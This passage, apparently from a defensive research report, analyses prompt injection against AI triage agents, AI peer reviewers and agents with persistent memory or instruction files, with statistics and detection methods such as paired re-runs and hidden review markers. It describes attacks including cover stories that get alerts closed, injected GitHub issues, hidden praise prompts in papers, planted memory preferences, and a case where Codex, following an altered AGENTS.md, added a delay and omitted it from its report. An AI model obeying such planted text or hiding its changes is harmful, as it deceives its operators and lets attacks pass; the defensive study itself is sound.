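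Other summarising agents have resisted injection better. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports that text injected into a security log succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) on five open models. That figure is an average over nine test conditions, so a particular model or prompt could have done much worse.

### Attacks that agents miss anyway

A triage agent may miss many real attacks even when nobody is trying to mislead it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

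Empty searches were a common cause of closed attack alerts. When an agent's searches found no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the agent may have looked in the wrong place. A fault in log storage could therefore raise the number of closed alerts, as an injection would. A defender who records how many log entries each search returned can tell the two apart.

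The exact miss rates may not apply elsewhere. Two kinds of scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and a single detection rule raised 187 of them. An agent that misjudges one of those alerts will probably misjudge many of the others, so the 225 alerts contain less information than 225 independent attacks would.

### The same cases with and without injected text

The background flip rate of about 10% quoted earlier for simulated alert triage comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). Canale simulated a technology company with 200 employees and had two Gemini models triage its alerts. Each model received the alert, up to 25 related events, some context such as the person's role and usual working hours, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed the alert if the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of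 at least 0.7.

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives but also closed many alerts about real attacks. Of 59 alerts in which part of an attack was visible to the model, the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 31 and Gemini 4 closed 21. In that run, a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to contained injected text, but Canale's next experiment suggests that the text contributed little to these closures.

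For that experiment, Canale generated the same simulated events with and without injected text, so that each case served as its own control. When half of all writable fields contained injected text, Flash-Lite encountered it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither closed a case because of it. Canale then filled every field that the attacker could write to during the attack itself. This led Flash-Lite to close one extra case, but it also left open three that it had closed without the text. Gemini 4 closed no extra cases.

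These counts are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if the injected text led the model to close one case in five, all 13 cases would stay open about 5% of the time. Seven cases would all stay open about as often if the text led it to close one in three. The evidence is weaker still if the model would have closed some of the 13 without the injected text, because the text can't cause a closure that would have happened anyway.

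With a background flip rate of 10%, one or two of 13 verdicts should change by chance, so the single closure is no evidence of an attack. But Canale also reports that repeating the triage at temperature 0 gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. The two figures must measure different things, because if a tenth of verdicts changed between identical runs, the chance of 169 matches would be about one in 50 million.

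Canale doesn't define the 10% or reconcile it with the repeated run. Plausibly, the two differ because the repeated run used the same 169 alerts, whereas adding text to an event changes what the model reads and may also change which events the earlier detectors pass to it. The 10% would then be closer to the effect of a placebo edit than to ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 4 isn't perfectly repeatable, though. In a later test, it closed an alert that it had kept open before, with no injected text in either run.

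### Cover stories

Canale's results mostly agree with Pandey and Bhujang's, although they look much better for the defender. The fixed text in Canale's paired test was mostly instructions, and blunt instructions also failed to change GPT-4o-mini's labels. Some instructions work on some systems. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, planted instructions in log fields and succeeded in up to 88% of attempts, according to Canale.

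Text that gives the model no instruction was more effective in Canale's simulation. An automated attacker wrote cover stories, which describe the attack as legitimate work such as approved maintenance, and could try several times on each case. Without a cover story, Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 cases. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22% closed on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without a cover story and another four of the remaining 24 on the attacker's first try.

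The 56% probably exaggerates the effect of the stories, because the attacker needed only one success in eight tries. If each try had a 10% chance of closing the case whatever the text contained, eight tries would close 57% of cases. Gemini 4's results don't fit that explanation. None of the 20 cases still open closed after three more tries each, though a 10% chance per try would have closed about five. Giving the models harmless text the same number of times would settle the question, but Canale reports no such control.

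A separate test avoids the problem by counting every story, not only the successful ones. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts and then gave it the stories, which had not been written for that model. It closed the case 28% of the time without injected text, 28% with the fixed instructions and between 36% and 40% with the cover stories. The comparison is imperfect because only 34 of the 46 cases had cover stories, but it suggests that the stories have a real and fairly modest effect.

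Cover stories are hard to find by searching for suspicious wording, because honest engineers write the same kind of thing. But more than 80% of the attacker's attempts backfired and led the model to call the case malicious. So several malicious verdicts on similar events, followed by a benign one, would be a useful warning sign.

### Limiting what the model can close

Canale's complete system relies less on the model's judgement. It uses fixed formulas to give each alert a risk score between 0 and 1. Alerts that score 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst, as do some rare and severe signals. The model classifies the rest, and a benign verdict closes an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9.

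Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but it lost none of the other 25 attacks because each had also raised at least one alert that stayed open. In three more periods, simulated after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

The cover stories also did less damage here. The automated attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. It got the targeted alert closed in two cases, but each attack had another alert whose text the attacker couldn't change. Seven cases are again too few to rule out occasional success.

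A defender therefore needs to count both closed alerts and lost attacks, which are attacks with no open alert left. An injection that closes one of an attack's five alerts does little harm, but closing the last open alert hides the whole attack. Grouping alerts by account or machine gives an approximate count of lost attacks.

The risk score is also a better safeguard than the model's confidence. The small models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence requirement never stopped them from closing an alert. The formulas behind the risk score don't interpret text, so the score doesn't depend on how persuasive a cover story is. If the agent starts to close more alerts at the same risk score, its threshold has probably shifted, but it may be working normally if it closes more only because more low-risk alerts are arriving.

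### A paired re-run, step by step

Canale could compare cases with and without injected text because the simulator produced both versions. In a real system, the defender has only the version that arrived and must construct the other one. For a closed alert, a paired re-run works like this:

1. Save exactly what the agent read, including the prompt, the log entries, the results of its searches and the model version. A search repeated a week later may return different records.
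2. Mark the text that an outsider could have written. The source of a field is a better guide than its wording, because a good cover story looks ordinary.
3. Make a second version of the alert with a placebo edit in place of the suspect text. A third version with nothing in its place is a useful check.
4. Have the agent judge each version several times, in new sessions without its memory. If it normally runs its own searches, supply the saved results so that both versions use the same evidence.
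5. Compare how often the agent closes each version, and pass the alert to a person if the suspect text makes closure clearly more likely.

Suppose the agent closes the original alert in nine of ten runs, the placebo version in two and the version without the text in three. Chance would produce a gap this large between the original and the placebo less than 1% of the time, so the suspect text probably caused the closure. If the agent closed all three versions about equally often, the text would have made little difference.

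An agent at temperature 0 may give the same verdict on every run, as in Canale's test with 169 alerts. Ten runs of one placebo edit then give little more information than a single run, so the defender should use ten different placebo edits instead.

The new session matters because asking an agent to reconsider its own decision can add more errors than it fixes. Tsegai and colleagues tested one design that reviewed its own work in the same session, and it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In their own design, one agent raises objections and another makes the final decision, and both are separate from the agent that investigated. This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

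In the last three simulated periods, Canale paid $6.03 for 470 calls to Gemini 4, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, the full test, with ten runs of each of three versions, would cost about 40 cents per alert. An organisation that closes 10,000 alerts a day would pay about $3,850 a day to test them all. A cheaper approach is to run a placebo version of each closed alert once and do the full test only if the verdict changes. If 10% of verdicts changed, 1,000 alerts a day would still need the full test, and the total would be 40,000 calls, or about $510 a day. Most of those changes would probably result from ordinary sensitivity to edits.

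### When removing the text removes the evidence

The paired re-run requires the defender to remove the suspect text and leave the evidence intact, but in a log the same field often contains both. If a command line includes a malicious command and a false claim that someone approved it, deleting the whole field also removes the evidence of the attack. The agent closed the original alert because of the false claim, and it closes the edited one because nothing in it looks dangerous. The verdicts match, so the defender wrongly concludes that the suspect text had no effect.

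The opposite mistake can occur when an engineer has given a true reason for an unusual action. Without that reason, the agent will flag a harmless alert, and the change in verdict looks like the effect of an injection even though the agent was right to consider the reason. Missing context also changed verdicts in Canale's simulation, where removing information about people's roles and working hours reduced the share of attacks that survived Flash-Lite's triage from 30% to 21%.

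Editing only the claim and keeping the command avoids the first mistake, but someone has to decide which words are the claim. Checking the claim is often better than deleting it. If the text cites a maintenance ticket, a program can look it up in the organisation's own records and report to the agent whether the ticket exists and covers the action.

A defender can also reverse the test by copying the suspect text into old alerts that the agent reliably flags. The evidence in those alerts stays the same, so if the agent closes more of them, the added text is the likely cause. The test works best when the suspect text makes a general claim of authority. A cover story written for one action may fail in other alerts even if it worked in the original.

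### The attempt on Datadog's repositories

Triage agents that sort issue reports have a similar weakness, because anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository. In early 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, targeted automated workflows on GitHub. It opened 16 pull requests and two issues between 27 February and 2 March, according to *When an AI agent came knocking* by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper. All three work for Datadog, a monitoring company whose repositories were among the targets.

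The two issues contained prompt injections aimed at a workflow in which Claude assigns each new issue to a team. The attacker instructed Claude to label every open issue, change the file that lists who is responsible for the code, and report a false result. The attacker also referred to some of Datadog's defensive instructions, and so apparently knew part of the prompt. Claude identified both issues as manipulation attempts and ignored the injected instructions.

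Two refusals are weak evidence that the workflow is safe. Hamsen and colleagues quote a test in which attackers given ten attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 58.4% of the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 8% of the time, and two in a row would fail about 84% of the time even against that model.

No count of triage decisions would have revealed the attempts, because two issues are far too few to change it noticeably. The only trace was in Claude's written explanations, where it said that the issues contained an attack. A defender can search explanations for such statements, but this mainly counts failed attacks, because an agent that obeys an injection is unlikely to report it.

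Datadog's separate AI reviewer, BewAIre, flagged a different part of the campaign. Two hours before the issues appeared, hackerbot-claw had opened two pull requests in another Datadog repository, with a command hidden in a file name. A workflow there ran the command. This was an ordinary code injection that didn't depend on misleading an AI. BewAIre reads code changes, and Datadog doesn't credit it with finding the injections in the issues.

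BewAIre's alert came 33 seconds after the first pull request opened. The workflow had tried to run the command 16 seconds before the alert, but the command failed. The second pull request arrived 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked. The attacker added a harmless commit on a new branch, but Datadog's rules protected the main branch, and the company found that no critical secrets were at risk. Its engineers merged a fix about 11 hours after the first alert.

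In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe BewAIre, which classifies each change as benign or malicious, gives a reason and alerts the security team. Datadog reports a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, which would mean about three false alarms a week on its nearly 10,000 weekly pull requests if almost all of them are harmless. It also reports a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5% on its test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes correctly passed, so if nearly all the harmless changes passed, the detection rate was at least about 87%.

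A second reviewer is useful here because it reads different material and reports to people who can act, but it is still a language model that reads text written by strangers. Datadog's staff tested BewAIre with prompt injections, but Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the injections worked.

BewAIre splits very large changes into pieces, judges each piece separately and keeps the most severe verdict. This should limit the damage from an injected prompt, because text planted in one piece might hide malicious code in that piece but can't cancel a malicious verdict on another.

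## Hidden instructions in AI-assisted peer review

In scientific peer review, as in alert triage, the reviewer reads text from the people being judged. Some conferences and journals let AI help assess papers, and some human reviewers hand the work to a chatbot even where the rules forbid it. Some authors who expect this have put hidden instructions in their papers to get better reviews. Conference organisers have also put hidden instructions in papers to catch reviewers who break the rules. They could calculate how often this test would wrongly accuse someone.

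### Requests for praise

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) with hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, *Nature* reported 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*. In two of them, the instruction was in white text on a white page. Neither count is a good measure of how common the practice is, because a search for known wording misses instructions phrased differently.

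The idea of hiding instructions in papers came from people who wanted to expose AI reviewers' vulnerability to them. A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces it to a social media post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues the next month. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that hidden instructions have since appeared in published papers. Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics article after its authors confirmed inserting one, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

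### What the instructions did to review scores

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) tested whether such instructions work. The test used 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Ten models reviewed the papers with nothing added, with a line praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a line criticising it and asking for low ones. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and Keuper counted 6 ("borderline accept") or higher as acceptance. By that standard, 43% of the human reviewers' scores were acceptances.

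| Model | Invalid scores | Accepted, nothing added | Accepted, praise added | Accepted, criticism added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
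| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |

The five models that always gave valid scores accepted nearly every paper with the praise and none with the criticism. The verdicts of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen barely changed, but these models also kept giving scores that don't exist on ICLR's scale, most often 4. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, the other three changed little mainly because they follow instructions badly in general, not because they resisted the injected line.

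Keuper also claims in the abstract that many models accepted more than 95% of papers with no hidden instructions. Only two of the ten did, although seven accepted more than half. One of those two acceptance rates is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is reported to have accepted 98% of papers, but 56% of its scores were invalid, so Keuper must have counted some invalid scores as acceptances or left them out of the calculation.

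Some newer models are less lenient. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same medians as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. A defender therefore has to measure how lenient a particular model is before interpreting a high acceptance rate.

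### How a high acceptance rate hides an injection

In Keuper's results, praise raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 points and Mistral Medium's by one. Mistral Medium already accepted 99% of papers, so its rate had almost no room to rise (a ceiling effect). It was no harder to manipulate, since criticism lowered its rate to zero.

In the bell-curve model from the first section, an injection that lowers the bar for acceptance by one standard deviation raises an acceptance rate of 43% to about 80%, but raises a rate of 95% only to 99.6%.

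The ceiling also increases the number of papers a defender needs. Suppose an injection always succeeds, and the defender knows which papers contain it. With a normal acceptance rate of 43%, four papers are enough, because the chance that all four would have passed anyway is 3%. With a normal rate of 95%, it takes 59 papers to bring that chance below 5%. If *Nature*'s 18 preprints had all gone to a reviewer that accepts 95% of papers, there would have been a 40% chance that all 18 were accepted even without hidden text.

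Data from *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) show the same effect within one model. The study tested 12 models on 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, with and without a hidden instruction. It then took the papers that a model had scored below 8 without the instruction and counted how many reached 8 with it. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash. I calculated the last two columns, assuming that papers already at 8 or higher stayed there.

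| Papers | At 8 or higher before | Success rate among the rest | At 8 or higher after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 84.7% | 29 points |
| ICLR 2023 | 70.5% | 69.4% | 91.0% | 20 points |
| ICLR 2025 | 86.7% | 62.6% | 95.0% | 8 points |

The instruction worked about equally well each time, but someone looking only at the share of high scores would think it was over three times as effective at NeurIPS 2022 as at ICLR 2025.

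GPT-5.4's scores hardly rose with the instruction, although most had room to. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 scored between 88% and 97% of papers below 8, and at most 5% of those papers reached 8 with it. Between 7% and 13% gained any points, but Li and colleagues don't report how many lost points or how often a placebo edit raises a score, so even these gains may be ordinary variation.

The same gap affects their claim that injection softened the written criticism. In Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews of low-scoring papers, the number of negative remarks fell in 38% to 41% of cases. A count that varies at random would fall about as often as it rises, so these decreases are no evidence of softening.

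### Scores, rankings and agreement with people

When a reviewer accepts nearly every paper, the full range of scores can still show a shift. Suppose a reviewer gives 50 of 100 papers an 8, 45 a 6 and five a 5, and accepts the 95 that got at least a 6. If ten papers contain a hidden instruction and all ten get an 8, their acceptance is little evidence of an effect, because there was a 60% chance that all ten would be accepted without it. But the chance that all ten would get an 8 without it is only about one in 1,000.

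If the instruction affects every paper, perhaps through a persistent injection, acceptance rises by only five points. But the average score rises from 6.95 to 8 and the standard deviation falls from 1.07 to zero, so the reviewer no longer ranks the papers.

An average can also hide a shift. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that manipulating papers barely changed the scores from one AI review system, AgentReview, probably because it scores nearly everything between 4 and 6. Another system had the smallest average change in the study, but its score changes had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so some papers' scores must have changed a lot. A defender who has each paper's scores from before and after manipulation should look at the individual changes as well as the average.

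Human scores can serve as an outside comparison because they shouldn't be affected by text that people can't see. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with ICLR's decisions on 504 papers. The model's scores would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time. A drop in that figure could reveal an injection that doesn't show up in acceptance rates.

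Correlation between AI and human scores is a weaker guide, because human reviewers agree so little with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.14 between human reviewers on 60 ICLR papers. GPT-5.1's correlation with the human reviewers was 0.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.12. A fall to zero from values that low is hard to detect. The standard error of the difference between two small correlations is roughly √(2/n) for batches of n papers each, so a fall from 0.26 to zero reaches two standard errors with about 120 papers per batch, and a fall from 0.12 with about 560.

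Some models would make the check useless from the start. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that, on 50 ICLR papers, the correlation between model scores and average human scores was 0.62 for one model and −0.01 for another.

The two AI reviewers in the 60-paper sample agreed much better, at 0.49, so a second AI reviewer is a more sensitive comparison if the hidden text can't influence it. Keuper found that tools that extracted the text stored in a PDF picked up invisible instructions, but a tool that read images of the pages did not. An AI reviewer that reads page images could provide a control series. It may misread formulas and tables, so the defender should first measure how much its scores differ from the usual ones on papers without hidden text. It will also read any injection that is visible on the page.

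### A test with a known error rate

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, used hidden instructions to detect AI-written reviews. Their method has four steps:

1. The organisers make a long list of phrases that could appear in a review. The best kind was an invented citation, with one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years, for a total of 109,989.
2. For each review, they draw one phrase at random as its marker.
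3. They hide an instruction in the reviewer's copy of the paper, telling any language model to include the marker in its review.
4. When the review arrives, they check whether it contains its own marker.

The random draw protects honest reviewers. Suppose a review written without AI happens to contain v of the N phrases on the list. The reviewer didn't know which phrase the organisers had drawn, so the chance that the review contains its marker is v/N. If the marker must appear at a fixed place, such as the start, v is at most 1.

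This calculation requires no assumptions about how people write. Detectors that look for an AI-like style will keep flagging anyone who naturally writes that way, but a randomly chosen marker is no more likely to match that person's review than anyone else's, unless the review contains many phrases from the list. Rao and colleagues therefore don't flag any review that contains more than a set number, k, of the phrases, so the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N for any human reviewer.

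A conference has to test thousands of reviews, so small chances of error add up. Rao and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of falsely accusing even one person. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With a limit of 5% and 10,022 reviews, the chance of a false accusation can be at most 0.0005% for each review. But for a review that contains a single phrase from the list, that chance is already 1 in 109,989, or 0.0009%. This exceeds the limit, so the organisers could never flag anyone.

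Rao and colleagues instead add up each review's actual risk of a false accusation. If the reviews contain T phrases from the list, counting a phrase once for each review it appears in, the chance of any false accusation is at most T/N. Most reviews contain none of the invented citations and add nothing to T. The 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 contained an average of 0.032 invented citations each, or about 320 in total, so the chance of any false accusation was at most about 0.3%.

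When T/N is too high, the organisers discard the reviews and phrases that contribute most to it. They do this before looking at which marker belongs to which review. Otherwise they could keep the reviews that happen to match their markers, and the guarantee would fail.

Rao and colleagues tested the method by adding 100 AI-written reviews that contained markers to the 10,022 reviews from 2021 and, separately, to 28,028 from 2024. When the markers were invented citations and the family-wise error rate was limited to 1%, the test detected all 100 both times and flagged no other reviews. With a limit of 0.1%, it detected 92.

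Short lists work badly. A set of 1,200 opening phrases caught only six of the 100 in 2021 and four in 2024 at the 1% limit. A list of 1,000 technical terms caught none, because nearly every real review contained at least one of them.

Catching AI-written reviews also depends on the model following the hidden instruction. When the instruction was in white text, the models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inserted the citation 98.6% of the time. When another model paraphrased the review, the citation survived at least 94% of the time, but the opening phrases never did.

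### ICML's use of markers in 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used a version of this method in 2026. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy B let them use language models to help understand papers and polish their reviews. Policy A banned language models at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spell checkers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

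*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. A person then checked every match, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

The test found 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 Policy A reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whose own submissions depended on their following the rules. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to these reciprocal reviewers, deleted the 795 reviews, and removed 51 reviewers who had used language models in more than half of their reviews.

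Agarwal and colleagues estimate the chance of any false match at 0.0001. Suppose, for illustration, that ICML had about 80,000 reviews and each happened to contain five phrases from the list. If each paper were assigned one phrase, organisers should expect two or three false matches (80,000 × 5/170,000). With two phrases per paper, each review would contain ten of the roughly 14 billion possible pairs, so the expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.00006.

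That error rate covers only coincidental matches. A match shows that a language model probably contributed to the review, but not that the model wrote the whole review or made the judgement. The organisers say the same, and don't claim that the flagged reviews were poor.

The 1% is also a minimum. Most of the models that ICML tested shortly before the submission deadline followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The total includes Policy B reviews, which weren't eligible for punishment, so the rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The statement doesn't include the number needed to calculate that rate.

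NeurIPS also hid instructions in 2026, and some reviewers noticed. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that one of them, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. Another, Sara Atito, saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were the same too, and not only the wording around them, the test would lack the random choice that protects honest reviewers, and a reviewer who naturally uses those phrases could match every time. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details.

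### Why markers can't find an attacker's instruction

A marker can identify a single review because the organisers chose an outcome that would almost never happen by chance. In the hypothetical example with ten manipulated papers, an 8 is only twice as likely with the injection as without it, so one high score is very weak evidence. An invented citation at the start of a review is about 100,000 times as likely if a model followed the hidden instruction as by coincidence. Organisers also know the chance of a coincidence from their own random draw, whereas anyone monitoring scores has to estimate the normal rate of high scores from past reviews, which may have come from a different model or mix of papers.

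When an attacker writes the hidden instruction, the defender doesn't know its wording, and its intended result is a good score, which many papers get honestly. Markers can serve as planted cases to test whether an agent obeys hidden text at all, but the result may not apply to other instructions. Most of the models ICML tried obeyed a request to include two harmless phrases, while GPT-5.4 in Li and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored a request for praise. An agent may insert the marker but refuse to raise a score, or omit the marker but obey a more persuasive instruction.

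A defender can look for hidden text, whatever its wording, by comparing the text stored in the PDF with the text a person would see on the page. Any substantial difference is worth checking, although organisers who use hidden markers will have to exclude their own.

Even that comparison fails when a submission contains no hidden text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rephrasing abstracts without changing the science raised scores by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first review had recommended rejection. Some of that higher rate may be chance, because a paper chosen for a bad first review will often do better on a second. A rephrased abstract contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt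 injection, but it moves scores in the same direction. A defender could still measure its effect with a paired re-run by replacing the abstract with several neutral rewrites and comparing the scores.

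## Injections that persist in memory and instruction files

A hidden instruction in a paper normally affects only the reviews of that paper. But some agents keep notes between sessions, and many read a file of standing instructions whenever they start work. If planted text gets into either place, it can affect later items that contain no suspect text, so there is nothing to remove from those items in a paired re-run.

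### From one document to later verdicts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced planted text through five open-source memory systems. Each test gave an agent a series of tasks, each in a new session, and added the text once to something the agent read. After each session, the memory system saved parts of the record, sometimes word for word and sometimes rewritten. Before the next session, it searched for entries related to the new request and placed them before that request. The agent could then act on the planted text without seeing the original document again.

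All five systems were susceptible, though the effects varied a good deal between them. The 155 series of tasks covered office work, travel, banking and messaging, so the results don't show how often a review agent would change its verdicts.

Text planted in memory affects a verdict only if the system stores and retrieves it and the agent follows it. Suppose a false preference is already stored, the system retrieves it for 30% of incoming changes, and the agent follows it half the time. The review agent in the first section would then approve about 40 of the 270 changes it would otherwise have flagged each month. If the same text were in an instruction file, the agent would read it in every session and, following it equally often, would approve 135 of them.

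Memory systems retrieve entries by topic, so a general attack could look like class suppression. The system would retrieve a stored note about database code mainly when a change contains database code, so the agent might stop reporting SQL injection and judge everything else as before.

Yang and colleagues measure an attack's success by the share of series in which it worked at least once and by the share of later tasks in which it worked. Someone monitoring verdicts needs the second figure, because the first can be high when the second is low. If planted text has a 5% chance of working in each of 34 later sessions, it will work at least once in 83% of such series but affect only one task in 20 on average.

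A planted entry can also survive in memory without the agent ever using it, so finding one doesn't prove that it caused a shift in verdicts. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures survival and use separately.

A stored entry can influence later sessions without looking like an instruction. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a help-desk agent reads a log entry from an outside address claiming that a user called Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records in its memory that he has them. In a later session, it trusts his requests more because of that record. The record is true and in the agent's own words, so a search for suspicious wording would probably miss it.

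### Planted preferences and altered instruction files

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant preferences in the memory of general-purpose AI assistants. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers identified about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, which had placed them behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives such a prompt as if the user had typed it, so marking outside text as untrusted wouldn't help.

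Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier could no longer be reproduced. The companies behind the attempts were all legitimate businesses promoting themselves. One was a security vendor that wanted assistants to treat it as an authority on security topics. A triage agent with a similar memory might begin to favour that vendor's assessments, but Microsoft reports no such case.

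NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated attack by the company's red team on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex reads project instructions from files named AGENTS.md and treats them as trusted. The team wrote a malicious software library and added it to a small test project. When the build step ran, the library overwrote AGENTS.md with new instructions.

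A developer had asked Codex to change a greeting. Codex followed instructions in the altered file to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its description of the change. It also inserted a comment to ask AI summarisers not to mention the delay.

An attacker who can run code through a library can already do a lot of damage. OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to that risk, according to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its report. But a review agent that reads the same file could apply the attacker's instructions to every change it judges, including changes that don't involve the library.

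The altered file would also be easy to miss because it was not in the project's version history. Deleting it would not end the attack, since the library could write it again at the next build.

*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a security triage agent reads outside text telling it to remember that traffic from one address belongs to an approved exercise. The agent then suppresses later alerts about that address. Roy and Basu built a filter that checks memory entries before an agent stores them and tested it on 1,000 invented entries, 50 of which were designed to suppress alerts. The filter blocked every entry from an unverified outsider, but only because its rules block all such entries, whatever they contain.

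That rule requires the filter to know where an entry came from. When a review agent summarises a stranger's pull request in its own notes, careless record-keeping might result in the agent being listed as the source, which would make the entry look internal. Roy and Basu also didn't measure whether stored entries changed a triage agent's verdicts.

There appears to be no published test of a preference stored in a code reviewer's memory, and no published, confirmed case of lasting blanket approval or class suppression in production. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because confirming one requires records that many operators may not keep. The closest evidence comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who measured a loss of detection when the prompt claimed that code was safe, though an instruction file may influence a real agent more or less than a prompt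 does.

### Telling a persistent injection from a model update

A persistent injection should start shifting verdicts soon after a memory write or file change, and only in agents that share that memory or file. Restoring an earlier version should end the shift. A model update also has a sudden effect, but it should reach every agent that uses the model, and restoring the memory or file won't undo it.

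Suppose two agents run on the same model with separate memories, and each judges the same 1,000 saved changes every month. The first agent's approvals rise from 730 to 800 and the second's from 730 to 735, so the first gains 65 more. With a background flip rate of 10%, each count has a standard deviation of about 7. The difference between the two increases depends on four counts, so its standard deviation is about 14, and 65 is more than four times that. If both agents had risen to about 800, a model update would be a better explanation than a change in memory.

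If agents on different models read the same instruction file and their verdicts shift on the same day, an update to one model can't explain the shift. But if a provider releases an update in stages, the update could be mistaken for an injection, because only some of the agents would change at first.

The change may also start less abruptly than expected. An agent that flags 18 SQL injection flaws a month will quite often go two or three days without finding one, so the date it stopped reporting them is uncertain by at least that much. The effect can also build up over time. Yang and colleagues found that an agent acting on a planted entry may save a record of what it did, which carries the same content into later sessions. Deleting the original entry then doesn't remove the copies.

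A reset may fix the problem only temporarily. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, distinguish one-off errors from errors whose cause remains, such as a malicious document still in a mailbox, which the agent will read again after a reset. If a shift in verdicts disappears after a reset and then returns, the defender should look for a source outside the memory, such as the malicious library in NVIDIA's example.

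A legitimate edit to an instruction file can produce the same pattern. The pattern therefore suggests that stored text caused the shift, but not that an attacker wrote that text.

### Clean-state replay

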